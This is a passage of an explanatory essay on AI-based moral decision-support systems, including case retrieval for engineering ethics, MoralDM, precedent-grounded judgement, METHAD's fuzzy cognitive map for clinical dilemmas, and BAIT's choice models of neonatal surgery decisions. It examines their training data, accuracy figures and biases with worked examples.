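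The program is built on the idea that past rulings show what abstract principles mean. An engineer who reads that she must hold public safety paramount can't tell from those words whether a loose handrail counts. But when the board explains a ruling, it often connects a provision to particular facts, and over many rulings these connections show what the provision covers. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, calls this defining a principle extensionally, meaning by its instances instead of by a general formula. The hypothesis came out of a study of hundreds of professional ethics opinions, according to *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*.

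McLaren tested whether the information connecting principles to facts was useful by comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked it. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem than either the reduced version or a program that searched the full text of the cases. The experts' explanations evidently contain useful information that a search for similar wording misses. The experiment did not test whether engineers make better decisions with this material.

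SIROCCO only proposes provisions and past cases. It doesn't predict what the board would decide about the user's case or make a recommendation, but its output does imply that these cases are the ones worth considering.

### Two rulings that point opposite ways

Suppose an engineer inspects a block of flats for an owner who is about to sell it. She finds that the balcony supports are rusting and could give way in about five years. The owner reminds her that the inspection is confidential and tells her to keep quiet. A program finds two rulings, both invented for this example.

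In the first case, an engineer found wiring in a block of flats that could start a fire at any moment, and kept quiet at the owner's request. The board ruled that he should have told the authorities. In the second case, an engineer inspecting a house for its seller found that the heating wasted fuel, and told the buyer. The board ruled that he should have kept this confidential.

| Feature | Wiring | Heating | Balconies |
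|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could be injured | Yes | No | Yes |
| The problem needs attention at once | Yes | No | No |
| The owner is about to sell | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else could find the fault in time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ruling | Report | Keep confidential | ? |

The balconies share one feature with the wiring case and three with the heating case, so a simple count favours confidentiality. If the risk of injury counted four times as much as any other feature, reporting would lead 4 to 3. The count also depends on how someone divides the facts. The second and fourth rows both reflect that there is still time, and merging them would cut the heating case's lead from two features to one. Measuring similarity therefore requires decisions about weight, just as balancing duties did.

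The engineer can do better by asking why each ruling came out as it did. If the heating ruling was made because only money was at stake, it gives her no reason to keep quiet about balconies that could collapse, however many features the two cases share. If the wiring ruling was made because nobody else would have prevented the fire, it applies to her only if nobody else will discover the rust. She can then check whether the buyer's survey will include the balconies. She may also notice that she could press the owner to tell the buyer, an option neither ruling considers.

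An engineer who reasons like this and then reports the rust has been persuaded. If she instead does whatever the board decided in the top-ranked case, she is deferring to the board and to the program's ranking.

### When rules outrank cases

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program that combines rules with analogies to model how people make moral choices. In one scenario, a food convoy is heading to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in a psychological study tended not to divert the convoy.

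MoralDM's rules add up the lives saved and lost, which gives +900 for diverting the convoy and −900 for doing nothing. The program normally chooses the higher total. It makes an exception if a sacred value is involved, meaning one that people refuse to trade against other things, such as not causing a death. If the totals also count as close to each other, the program chooses the option that does not violate the sacred value. Two totals A and B are close when

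|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

where k is between 0 and 1, and a higher k makes the program less sensitive to numbers. Because of the sacred value, MoralDM raises k from 0 to 1, treats the totals as close and leaves the convoy alone. The formula does not actually give this result. The totals are 1,800 apart, and the limit with k at 1 is only 900. Either the published description omits a step or the formula contains a slip.

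The other half of the program compares the new scenario with every case in its library, looking for a similar structure of causes and effects. The convoy matches a case about moving road-safety money from an area where it saves 50 lives a year to one where it would save 200. MoralDM had chosen not to move that money, so the analogy also supports leaving the convoy alone. When several past cases are similar enough, the program chooses the option supported by the most cases.

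If the rules and the analogies disagree, MoralDM follows the rules. Cases affect its choice only when the rules give no answer, so a clear case can never correct a bad rule, even though a casuist would want it to. The program can also store its own decisions as new cases. Agreement between the rules and the analogies is then weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same rules may have decided the earlier case.

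Dehghani and colleagues tested MoralDM against the results of two psychological studies. They report that the program can account for those results and that it improves as it accumulates examples. This makes it a successful model of human judgement, but if a relief coordinator followed its advice, 900 more people would die than if she diverted the convoy.

### Precedents that bind

Language models remove the need to encode each case by hand. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) convert cases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are closer together when the texts are more similar. Their system retrieves the past cases nearest to the new one. A judge, who can be a person or a language model, marks each as a precedent or not applicable. The system then derives the decision from the outcomes of the precedents.

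Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups rated how toxic social media posts were. These tasks are very different from decisions about surgery or structural safety. For comparison, Chen and Zhang had people and language models judge with written guidelines instead of precedents. Decisions made with precedents matched the group's reference answers significantly more often in four of the five groups. The gain was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for language models.

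These improvements were significant only when the precedents were binding. After reviewing the cases, participants also made a final decision that did not have to follow them, and those decisions were not significantly better than decisions made with guidelines. The benefit therefore came from a procedure in which participants only decided which cases applied, not just from reading and thinking about relevant cases.

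That may be a good tradeoff for moderating a forum. A community's standards largely determine which comments belong there, so matching its past decisions is close to being right. But an ethics board's past decisions can be consistent and still mistaken. The procedure also leaves more to the judge than it appears to. Chen and Zhang describe a precedent as a case that falls on the same side of the decision as the new one, so the engineer would already have to think that she should report the balconies before she could mark the wiring ruling as a precedent. She could reach her verdict first and then choose the precedents that produce it. If she recorded her choices, a colleague could at least see where the two of them disagree, an advantage Chen and Zhang point out.

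A similarity score between embeddings also doesn't show which aspects of two cases are alike. The convoy case might score closest to another story about a famine, even though its moral structure is closer to the road-safety case. ProEthica, a system still under development, addresses this for engineering ethics by using language models to extract components such as roles, obligations and constraints from a case. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* describes how it then retrieves NSPE precedents by combining text similarity with mappings between these formal concepts. This should make a match easier to question, as long as the model has extracted the right components. If it records the owner's demand for silence as an obligation and overlooks the tenants, the comparison will be misleading even though it is clear.

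### Who chooses the cases

A list of cases seems less likely than a verdict to replace the user's judgement, because she still has to work out which cases fit, but there is little evidence for this. Five ethicists graded Truth-Teller's texts, and McLaren measured whether SIROCCO found relevant material, so neither test examined how users reason after seeing the output. Chen and Zhang's participants were free to depart from the precedents and did so, which suggests that seeing cases does not by itself make people follow them. But these were lay people judging online comments, and a professional may be less willing to depart from a ruling by her own profession's board.

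However carefully a user thinks, she can only consider the cases she sees. The NSPE board has seven members, all licensed engineers appointed by the society's president, so its rulings on when an engineer may break a client's confidence come from people whose profession depends on clients. This doesn't show that the rulings are biased, but a board that included tenants might have drawn the line elsewhere. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* also warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have since changed, yet a program that ranked cases by similarity alone could put one of those opinions first.

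The mix of cases in a library can also bias the advice unintentionally. Suppose a library contains 40 rulings against engineers who revealed a client's secret and 10 against engineers who kept quiet about a danger. This imbalance might arise because clients know when someone has betrayed them, while tenants seldom learn that a danger was kept from them. If all 50 cases resembled the engineer's equally, a program that showed her five would on average show four that favour silence. She could weigh all five carefully and still lean towards silence because the library holds more cases of that kind. A program that followed the majority of similar cases would usually recommend silence for the same reason.

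The person who describes a case also influences the answer. Arras observes that doctors, nurses and social workers usually supplied the facts for case studies in medical ethics, and so framed the problems in their own terms. His example is the label "maternal/fetal conflicts" in obstetrics, which can obscure a conflict between the mother and the professionals treating her. Similarly, the short description of the tuberculosis case mentions that the patient uses intravenous drugs, but not why he keeps leaving his room. If he leaves because nobody visits him, the staff may have better options than locking him in, but a comparison based on that description would not reveal them.

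Designers also shape a system's advice when they choose its rules. The designers of MedEthEx, for example, left out harm to anyone but the patient. But a reader can find a gap in a rule with four conditions much more easily than she can notice that a ruling is missing from a collection of 650. On the other hand, a detailed case gives a user more grounds for disagreement than a bare rule does, because it often includes facts that its author thought unimportant but that she can use to argue that the ruling was wrong or does not apply to her.

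As a safeguard, the program could always show the closest ruling on each side. The engineer would then see both the wiring and the heating cases, even if the library held far more cases on one side. But this would make settled questions look open. An engineer who had found an existing fire risk would also see the heating ruling, as if it were a serious argument for silence. Users could also search for cases themselves, and the NSPE database lets them search by subject, keyword, year and section of the code. But an engineer who searches for "confidentiality" will probably find different cases from one who searches for "public safety", and she may choose the term that suits the answer she already prefers.

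## Learning the balance of medical principles from textbook cases

The engineer with the rusting balconies has to weigh the retrieved cases herself. A program can instead use past cases to set the weight of each moral principle in advance, then give the user a single recommendation. METHAD, the hospital adviser that Meier and Hein presented in 2023, works this way. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of ethicists and engineers in Munich built it. The ethicists advised on which considerations to include and which ones affect others. A learning algorithm then set the strength of each effect by fitting 69 cases.

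MedEthEx dealt only with patients who refuse treatment. METHAD covers any dilemma about whether to start, continue or stop a treatment, including cases about children, pregnancy and the end of life. It can't help with the other questions people bring to ethics committees, such as whether to tell relatives a diagnosis.

### Twenty answers about one patient

The user enters up to 20 values, alone or with the patient, starting with the patient's present health and what would probably happen without the treatment. The program needs this baseline because an extra month of life may mean little to one patient and a great deal to another.

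For beneficence, she enters how much the treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and how likely each effect is. If possible, the patient also sets a slider between living longer and living better. For non-maleficence, she enters the possible losses, their likelihood and the patient's willingness to take the risk.

The questions about autonomy begin with whether the patient is an adult and can make the decision. Doctors usually treat this capacity as something a patient either has or lacks. Meier and colleagues added two levels in between, because patients without full capacity can often still express preferences. If capacity is impaired, the user enters how well any advance directive fits the current decision and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, the recommendation should depend only on benefits and harms.

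### From answers to a number

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts (nodes) joined by weighted connections. An increase in one concept raises another if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, and others stand for the principles and the final recommendation. This leaves too few nodes for each of the 20 answers to have its own, so some answers, perhaps the size and likelihood of a benefit, must be combined.

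At each step, every node multiplies the values of the nodes that feed into it by the weights of their connections and adds up the results. An S-shaped function then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A common choice is

value = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose the autonomy node depends on two facts, with invented weights of 0.8 for full capacity and 0.5 for being an adult. For an adult with full capacity, the total is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which the function turns into about 0.79. For a 16-year-old with full capacity, the total is 0.8 and the value is about 0.69. The curve flattens towards the top, so doubling the adult's total to 2.6 would raise the value only to about 0.93.

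The node passes its value to the nodes it influences, and the calculation repeats until the values settle. The value of the output node is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it). Meier and colleagues count 0.5 or higher as approval.

They also plot how the output changes from step to step. When a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment, the curve first rises sharply because of the medical benefit, then falls as the effect of the refusal reaches the output. This order probably depends on how many connections each fact passes through, which has no moral significance, even though the curve looks like a person having second thoughts.

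Meier and colleagues chose this design as a compromise between deep neural networks and logical rules. A deep neural network would need far more cases, and its nodes would have no meaning that an ethicist could check. Logical rules like those in MedEthEx are easy to read, but they handle matters of degree badly, and covering every combination of factors would take a very long list of rules.

### Whose answers count as correct

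The training method requires a definite answer, or label, for every case, but moral dilemmas seldom have an established one. Meier and colleagues considered three sources of labels. They rejected court rulings because these depend partly on factors irrelevant to medical ethics, and because what is legal is not always ethical. They rejected public surveys because a survey question can't hold all the detail of a real case. They chose cases from clinical ethics committees.

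The first objection also partly applies to committees, since a hospital committee is unlikely to recommend something illegal. The second is about the format of a survey, so it would count equally against a survey of doctors. Neither objection shows that committees tend to be right.

The labels can also be opinions or guesses rather than actual committee decisions. To limit regional influence, the team took its cases from seven published collections instead of its own hospital's records. The source often suggested a preferred solution, so a label could be a textbook author's opinion. Where the source suggested none, the team's own ethicists in Munich specified what a committee would most likely decide.

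The team also had to turn each story into numbers, and it entered these at the same time as the label. Someone who has just read that the committee overrode a confused patient may be quicker to rate the patient's capacity as marginal instead of moderate. The numbers would then fit the label better than they would for a doctor who has to enter them before anyone knows the answer.

The team expanded the collection with variants of the cases, each with a single value changed, so that the algorithm can learn which facts make a difference. But no casebook contains these variants, so the team presumably labeled them itself.

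### Fitting the weights

A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, finds the weights. It starts with random guesses, each a complete set of weights for the map. It selects the guesses whose outputs come closest to the labels and combines them into a new generation, adding random mutations at intervals. The search stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve.

Meier and colleagues trained the map on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third. They did this for three divisions of the cases (three-fold cross-validation) and kept the mix of case types the same each time. Because the search involves chance, they trained ten models for each division and averaged the results.

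The outputs agreed with the labels on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. On average, they deviated from the labels by 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. An output that counts as wrong can be closer to its label than one that counts as right. For example, an output of 0.45 is wrong if the label is 0.6, while an output of 0.55 is right if the label is 1.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
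|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

The mental health figure means little, because each test could include only one such case. The drop from 92% to 75% is more informative. Each training set had about 46 original cases for 54 weights, so many different sets of weights could probably fit the cases almost equally well but give different answers for a new patient. MedEthEx had the same weakness, since a different rule also fit all four of its training cases.

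It is hard to tell how good 75% is. Meier and colleagues do not report what share of the labels favoured treatment, and if it was 70%, a program that always recommended treatment would have scored 70%. Nor did they have a second group of ethicists label the cases independently, which would have shown how often people agree. The test may also have been easier than it looks if a case and its near-copy were split between the training and test sets, and they do not explain how they handled this.

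For a doctor, the deviation of 0.23 matters as much as the rate of agreement. Meier and colleagues present the decimal output as a way to flag borderline cases that need more scrutiny. But if the map returns 0.7 for her patient, a typical error could put the label at 0.47, on the other side of the line. The 0.7 indicates how strongly the map favours treatment, on a scale that the labellers applied by judgement, and shouldn't be read as a probability or a share of committees.

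### When a competent patient refuses

In its first tests, METHAD had one serious failing. Its outputs were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels when fully competent patients refused treatment that would have helped them greatly. The standard textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Most ethicists agree that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die, and Meier and colleagues point out that the law protects it.

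A simplified calculation with invented weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the expected benefit of the transfusion is 0.9 and raises the output with a weight of 3. The patient's autonomy is still 0.79 and, because she is refusing, lowers the output with a weight of 2. The total, 2.7 − 1.58 = 1.12, gives an output of about 0.75. If the label were 0.2, the output would be 0.55 too high, and the program would recommend transfusing her against her will. If autonomy had a weight of 5 instead, the total would be −1.25 and the output about 0.22.

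The training cases gave the algorithm little basis for settling on the larger weight. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, explains that patients usually want treatments with large benefits and small risks. Benefit and autonomy therefore both favoured treatment in the vast majority of training cases, and they conflicted in too few for the algorithm to learn which should take priority.

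The algorithm's scoring method probably made this worse. If 3 of 46 training cases were competent refusals and the map missed each by 0.5, those errors would together add only about 0.03 to the average deviation. An error that would force a transfusion on someone counts the same as an equally large error about a treatment that hardly matters.

The team corrected the problem by adding variants in which autonomy determines the outcome. METHAD then did best on refusal cases, with 92% agreement in testing.

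The repair was ordinary in that the team kept all the original labels for the refusals and gave the algorithm more examples of what it had failed to learn.

But the team could recognise the failure because it was already sure of the answer. The algorithm had found a pattern in the cases, that large benefits justify treatment, and nothing in the cases showed that this pattern was wrong. The ethicists rejected it because it violated a principle they would not give up. They added cases until the outputs followed that principle, and in doing so decided how much weight autonomy should have. At least in this part of the map, the weights express the team's view, even though they look learned from experience.

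That is reassuring for competent refusals, where the team's view is widely shared. It is less reassuring for futile treatment, where a family may want to continue but the doctors see no point. METHAD agreed with the labels on only 60% of those test cases. If the team added variants until agreement reached 92%, the map would have learned one position on a question that divides ethicists. Without added variants, its position would depend on which cases the casebooks happened to include. Agreement with the labels can't show which approach would give better advice.

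A designer could instead write a fixed rule into the program that protects competent patients' refusals. Anyone could then see the rule and object to it. But it would need exceptions. Meier notes that avoiding harm may override a pregnant woman's refusal if her baby's life is also at risk, a claim that many would dispute. The inputs Meier and colleagues describe all concern a single patient, so a rule based on them could not recognise this situation.

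### Objections and replies

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the METHAD article with responses from other researchers. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists a dozen commentaries and an editorial from that issue. Meier and colleagues replied in *Clinical Ethics* (2022). In the reply's abstract on PhilArchive, they divide the commentaries into criticisms of how they developed METHAD and doubts about whether hospitals should use such systems at all.

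Some critics doubted that there was a problem to solve. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022) called the project "a technically sweet solution to a non-problem" in the title of their commentary. Barwise and Pickering, in *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022), considered the problem poorly defined. In a later article, Meier replies that committees do important but labour-intensive work and sometimes take a long time to respond. A program could certainly be faster, but a committee also lets the people involved hear each other's reasons. Meier and colleagues concede that METHAD's process will always be more opaque than a good discussion among skilled ethicists. In their editorial, *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) treat accuracy as only one of two goals of decision-making in clinical ethics, so even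 perfect agreement with the labels would not show that a system met the other goal.

Barwise and Pickering also questioned how representative the training cases were. All seven collections are in English, which limits how far they can correct for regional influence. Casebook authors may also prefer instructive dilemmas to typical ones. Meier and colleagues accept that the training set is too small and say that METHAD would need hundreds of new cases.

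*Automating Justice* (Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2022) also criticized the omission of justice, describing its automation as an ethical responsibility of the field. Meier and colleagues had left the principle out because there is no agreed theory of fair distribution. Some theories put individual freedom first, others equal access or the greatest total benefit, and national health systems follow different ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries' guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds differed widely. The team did not want to build in one country's answer, so users have to settle questions of justice themselves.

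This is a good reason not to impose a single theory of justice, but leaving justice out still affects the advice. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed and would both benefit, METHAD can recommend intensive care for both. Each recommendation is reasonable for that patient alone, but neither indicates that following it would mean refusing the other patient. A warning that the output does not account for scarcity would help, and it would not require a theory of justice.

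In *Wrongful Birth*, Sabatello (2022) criticised moral tools that lack disability ethics. METHAD's inputs carry this risk because, as Meier and colleagues acknowledge, people without a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. The team lets users choose a suitable questionnaire and encourages them to involve the patient. Neither measure helps with a newborn, who cannot answer, so a doctor's low estimate would enter the calculation uncorrected.

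In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) compared METHAD with their ADC model, which considers the agent's character and intentions as well as the deed and its consequences. Intentions could matter when a surrogate speaks for a patient. For example, a METHAD user enters how well a son knows his mother's wishes, but not whether he will inherit her house.

How the map balances principles is also disputed. DeMarco, Ford and Rose (2022) judged its "implicit fuzzy specifications" inferior to explicit balancing, in which a person would state why one principle outweighs another in the case at hand. METHAD's nodes do have names, however, and Meier points out that ethicists can compare each learned weight with their own intuitions. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, uses a fuzzy cognitive map for moral decisions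 as one of four examples of medical software, and finds little data on what explanations do for users. A doctor who learned that autonomy had a weight of 5 would still not know why. The weight would be 5 because that value made the outputs fit the labels, which is not a moral reason she could compare with her own, so she could either defer to the people who supplied the labels or ignore the number.

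### Since the pilot

METHAD appears to have remained a pilot. *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022) describes the technical side, and the project's website, *METHAD*, still reports a database of 69 cases. Meier's 2026 article repeats the 75% figure and mentions neither a newer version nor a clinical trial. He considers it good for a first study but far too low for use with patients, and would leave real decisions to people for now.

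He would like a future tool to give both a definite numerical verdict, as METHAD does, and a justification in words. The justification would help a doctor only if it gave the reasons that produced the number. A program could also compose a plausible argument for 0.7 after the map had calculated it, and the doctor might be persuaded by considerations that played no part in the result.

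## Learning from the recorded choices of professionals

Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT), the method behind the newborn model of ten Broeke and colleagues, uses a choice experiment with doctors to learn how much weight they give each fact about the baby, without anyone having to judge whether their decisions were right. METHAD's developers, by contrast, had to settle the right answer to each case before its algorithm could learn anything.

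The statistical methods come from economics, where researchers use them to predict what consumers, citizens or patients will choose. Ten Broeke and colleagues apply them to small groups of experts because people find it hard to explain their decisions, especially moral ones. For example, a surgeon's choices may show how much birth weight matters to her even if she can't say.

### From choices to weights

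For the pilot in Groningen, two paediatric surgeons and two neonatologists named 14 factors and gave each two to four levels. Birth weight, for example, could be 500, 650, 800 or 1,500 grams, and the parents could favour comfort care, have doubts about surgery or favour it. The levels allow about 5.7 million combinations. Some would never occur, such as a baby born at 24 weeks who weighs 1,500 grams, but millions remain.

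An efficient design selects the few scenarios that reveal most about the weights. If every heavy baby in the experiment also had a good brain scan, nobody could tell which of the two had influenced the doctors, so the design has to vary them separately. A case in which every doctor would operate also reveals little about how doctors trade one factor against another. In the pilot, eleven neonatologists and four surgeons each judged the same 35 scenarios, which produced 525 choices between surgery and comfort care.

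The model is a binary logit. It adds the weights of a baby's features to a constant. The same kind of S-shaped function as in METHAD then turns the total, V, into the probability that an expert would recommend surgery:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−V))

The software adjusts the weights until the 525 recorded choices are as probable as it can make them.

The constant came out at −8.830, which on its own corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 7,000. A baby's favourable features have to lift the total from there. Take the girl born at 26 weeks who weighs 800 grams and whose parents are unsure, and suppose her brain scan is good and she has no congenital disorder. Counting only these five factors, which are the heaviest in the pilot:

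V = −8.830 + 1.656 (26 weeks) + 1.835 (800 grams) + 2.782 (good scan) + 1.752 (no disorder) + 1.729 (unsure parents) = 0.924

That gives a probability of about 72%.

### What the parents want

The parents' wishes can change which option most experts would recommend. Suppose the baby in the sample output of 18%, which corresponds to a V of −1.516, has parents who favour comfort care. If they favoured surgery instead and nothing else changed, V would rise by 2.154 to 0.638, and the probability would be about 65%. If they were unsure, the probability would be 55%, so most of the increase comes from the parents no longer favouring comfort care.

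The same 2.154 has less effect when the case is clear. It would raise a baby's probability from 1% to only 8%. The S-shaped curve gives the parents the most influence in borderline cases, which many doctors would probably think is right.

But the doctor is using the figure to advise the same parents. If she tells them that 65% of experts would operate, they may take it as an independent opinion about their baby, even though much of the figure reflects the preference they had already stated. She could avoid this by showing them the output for each of the three possible preferences.

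### How well the model fits

Ten Broeke and colleagues report a McFadden's rho-squared of 0.32. This measure compares the model with a coin toss:

rho-squared = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood of a coin toss)

A log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the choices people made. For 525 coin tosses it is 525 × ln(0.5), or −364, and for the model it was −245. This means that the model typically assigned a probability of about 63% to the option the expert chose, compared with 50% for the coin. It does not mean that the model explains 32% of the choices.

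No model of the whole group could get close to 100%, because the experts disagreed. If nine of the 15 choose surgery for a baby, the best prediction for each of them is a 60% chance of choosing it. A fairer test compares the share of experts the model predicts would choose surgery with the share who did. These differed by 4.5 percentage points on average, which is less than one doctor in 15.

This result may overstate how well the model predicts new cases, because the researchers made the comparison on the same 35 scenarios they had used to estimate the weights. The model had 22 adjustable numbers to fit 35 shares. METHAD did clearly worse on cases that had not been used to train it, and the pilot did not test its model on new cases.

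### The Dutch national study

Van Varsseveld and colleagues repeated the experiment across the Netherlands. Of the 109 experts they invited, 62 took part: 45 neonatologists, 16 paediatric surgeons and a physician assistant. Rho-squared was 0.27, within the range of 0.2 to 0.4 that they count as a good fit, and the mean deviation was 5.8 points. The fit was slightly looser than in the pilot, but this model is probably the better guide for a new baby because it drew on four times as many experts and had only 15 parameters.

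The brain ultrasound carried the most weight, with a relative importance of 20%. The odds of recommending surgery rose about fourfold when the prognosis went from bad to intermediate, and about fourfold again when it went from intermediate to good. In the earlier example of Smit, entering a bad scan as "good prognosis" would have raised the output from about 20% to the 80% she read.

A factor's relative importance is the largest difference it can make, divided by the sum of the largest differences that all the factors can make. It therefore depends on the range of values the designers chose for each factor. In the pilot, birth weight was the third most important factor, ahead of the parents' preference. If the heaviest baby had weighed 800 grams instead of 1,500, birth weight would have ranked below the parents' preference, even with the doctors' views unchanged.

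### How the choice of experts changes the advice

The two studies asked about the same dilemma and produced noticeably different weights. The pilot percentages here follow from its published weights.

| Factor | Importance in the Groningen pilot | Importance in the national study |
|---|---|---|
| Gestational age | 17% | 10% |
| Brain ultrasound | 17% | 20% |
| Birth weight | 15% | 13% |
| Parents' preference | 13% | under 10% |
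| Congenital disorders | 11% | 10% |
| Stability of the circulation | 3% | 11% |

Suppose half the experts in each group would operate on a baby with a stable circulation. If her circulation became unstable despite maximal support, the share who would operate would fall to about 36% in the pilot model and about 18% in the national model. A doctor using the pilot model would see a divided group, while one using the national model would see something close to a consensus for comfort care. Part of the gap may be chance, since 15 doctors is a very small sample, but the doctor at the bedside gets only one number and can't tell how much of it is due to chance.

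The mix of professions matters too. Nationally, surgeons recommended surgery in 62% of their answers and neonatologists in 57%. The child's circulation had an importance of 15% for surgeons and 10% for neonatologists. Van Varsseveld and colleagues suggest that surgeons may think more about whether the child will survive the operation, and neonatologists about whether she will be severely impaired later. If that is right, choosing which profession's answers to use is partly a moral decision.

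Suppose 80% of surgeons but only 50% of neonatologists would operate on a particular baby. Pooling the national study's 45 neonatologists and 16 surgeons would give 58%, while weighting the two professions equally would give 65%. The lower figure reflects how many doctors of each kind work in Dutch hospitals and answered the invitation, not whose judgement is better.

Differences between hospitals are harder to interpret. In the four centres with the most participants, the share of answers in favour of surgery ranged from 53% to 63%. Van Varsseveld and colleagues warn that one or a few participants could explain such differences. In a centre with seven participants, one doctor who switched from recommending surgery in 57% of scenarios to all of them would raise the centre's share by six points. The researchers conclude that Dutch experts share a relatively harmonious set of norms and values.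 The averages only weakly support this, because two centres could each recommend surgery for 57% of the babies and still disagree about which babies.

Patterns found in a small group may also not hold in a larger one. In her thesis on the pilot, *A new approach to artificial intelligence for decision support*, ten Broeke (2020) found that more experienced doctors advised against surgery more often and were more confident, at 78% on average compared with 69% for the less experienced. Nationally, though, doctors with five to 15 years' experience recommended surgery most often, in 62% of their answers, compared with 57% for those with less than five years and 55% for those with more than 15. A hospital that built its adviser on the pilot would have wrongly expected its least experienced doctors to recommend surgery most often.

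Ten Broeke and colleagues recognise that the experts' misjudgements could carry over into the advice and then into real decisions. They recommend choosing the experts carefully, having a surgeon and a neonatologist decide each scenario together where numbers allow, and recruiting across the country. A national pool dilutes the habits of one hospital but can't correct a habit that the whole profession shares. It also includes no nurses, parents or adults who were born very early.

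They also suggest updating the model with each real decision. This would replace invented cases with those of real babies, but the model's estimates could then influence the data it learns from. If doctors see the 65% estimate and some of them defer to it, more of them will choose surgery, and the next estimate will be higher even without any new reason to operate. The hospital could prevent this by recording each doctor's choice before she sees the output.

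Several of the researchers have a financial or professional interest in the method. Councyl, a company that grew out of Delft University of Technology, develops and sells BAIT. Caspar Chorus and Nicolaas Heyning, who worked on both newborn studies, co-founded the company, and ten Broeke is associated with it and wrote her thesis as an intern there. Both papers disclose the connection, and the hospital doctors on the pilot declare no competing interests. People connected with the seller designed the experiments. That doesn't make the results wrong, but van Varsseveld and colleagues themselves say the model still needs validation with real cases.

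### Latent class models

The binary logit in the newborn studies estimates a single set of weights for everyone, so an output of 59% doesn't show whether the doctors all lean slightly towards surgery or are split into two groups, each nearly certain that the other is wrong.

A latent class model can. It assumes that the group consists of a few classes of people, each with its own weights, and it estimates the weights and the size of each class together. Nobody has to sort the doctors beforehand, because the model infers the classes from which choices tend to go together. For two classes, the overall probability is

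p = (share of class A × p in class A) + (share of class B × p in class B)

Suppose 60% of the doctors belong to a class that looks mainly at survival, and 95% of this class would operate on a certain baby. The other 40% look mainly at later disability, and only 5% of them would operate. The share of all the doctors who would operate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. A doctor who sees only the 59% may think that her colleagues are individually unsure about the case. If she sees the figures for each class, she learns that the answer depends on how much later disability should count, and she can ask herself and the parents that question.

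*Computer Says I Don't Know* applies the model to a different kind of decision, using data from an experiment in which people supported or opposed a national transport scheme. The scheme could raise or lower vehicle tax, travel time, injuries and deaths, so 16 questions cover every combination. In her dissertation, *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Martins Martinho Bessa (2022) presents this work as an illustration of moral uncertainty and does not claim any measured effect on how people build or use such systems.

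Applying the model to the newborn dilemma would take more data, because three classes with 15 numbers each, plus two numbers for the class sizes, make 47 numbers to estimate from 62 experts. Analysts would also have to interpret each class from its list of weights. One might label a class "mainly survival", while another might read the same weights as optimism about surgery. Even so, an uncertain description of the experts' disagreement seems more useful to a doctor than an average that hides it.

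### What the weights leave out

Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) warn in a review that discrete choice models, which include the logit, will probably produce wrong results on moral questions because they capture only some characteristics of moral decisions. Chorus co-founded Councyl, so one of the method's proponents shares this criticism. The most detailed evidence for it comes from research on who should receive a donated kidney.

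That research continues work that began with crowdsourced judgements. In the Moral Machine experiment, members of the public judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and other researchers trained models on the answers to predict individual and group judgements. To find out what such models miss, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants said which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their choices.

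Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't give each fact a constant weight. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, having heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. The importance of one fact could also depend on another. Two participants thought a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

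BAIT can represent a threshold if each level of a factor has its own weight. The pilot did this for gestational age, and the result looks like a threshold. Going from 24 to 26 weeks adds 1.656 to V, while going from 26 to 28 adds only 0.195. The national study used one weight per factor to keep the model easy to interpret, so it treated both steps as equal. Interactions between factors are harder to include, because 14 factors form 91 pairs and 35 scenarios are too few to estimate a separate weight for each pair.

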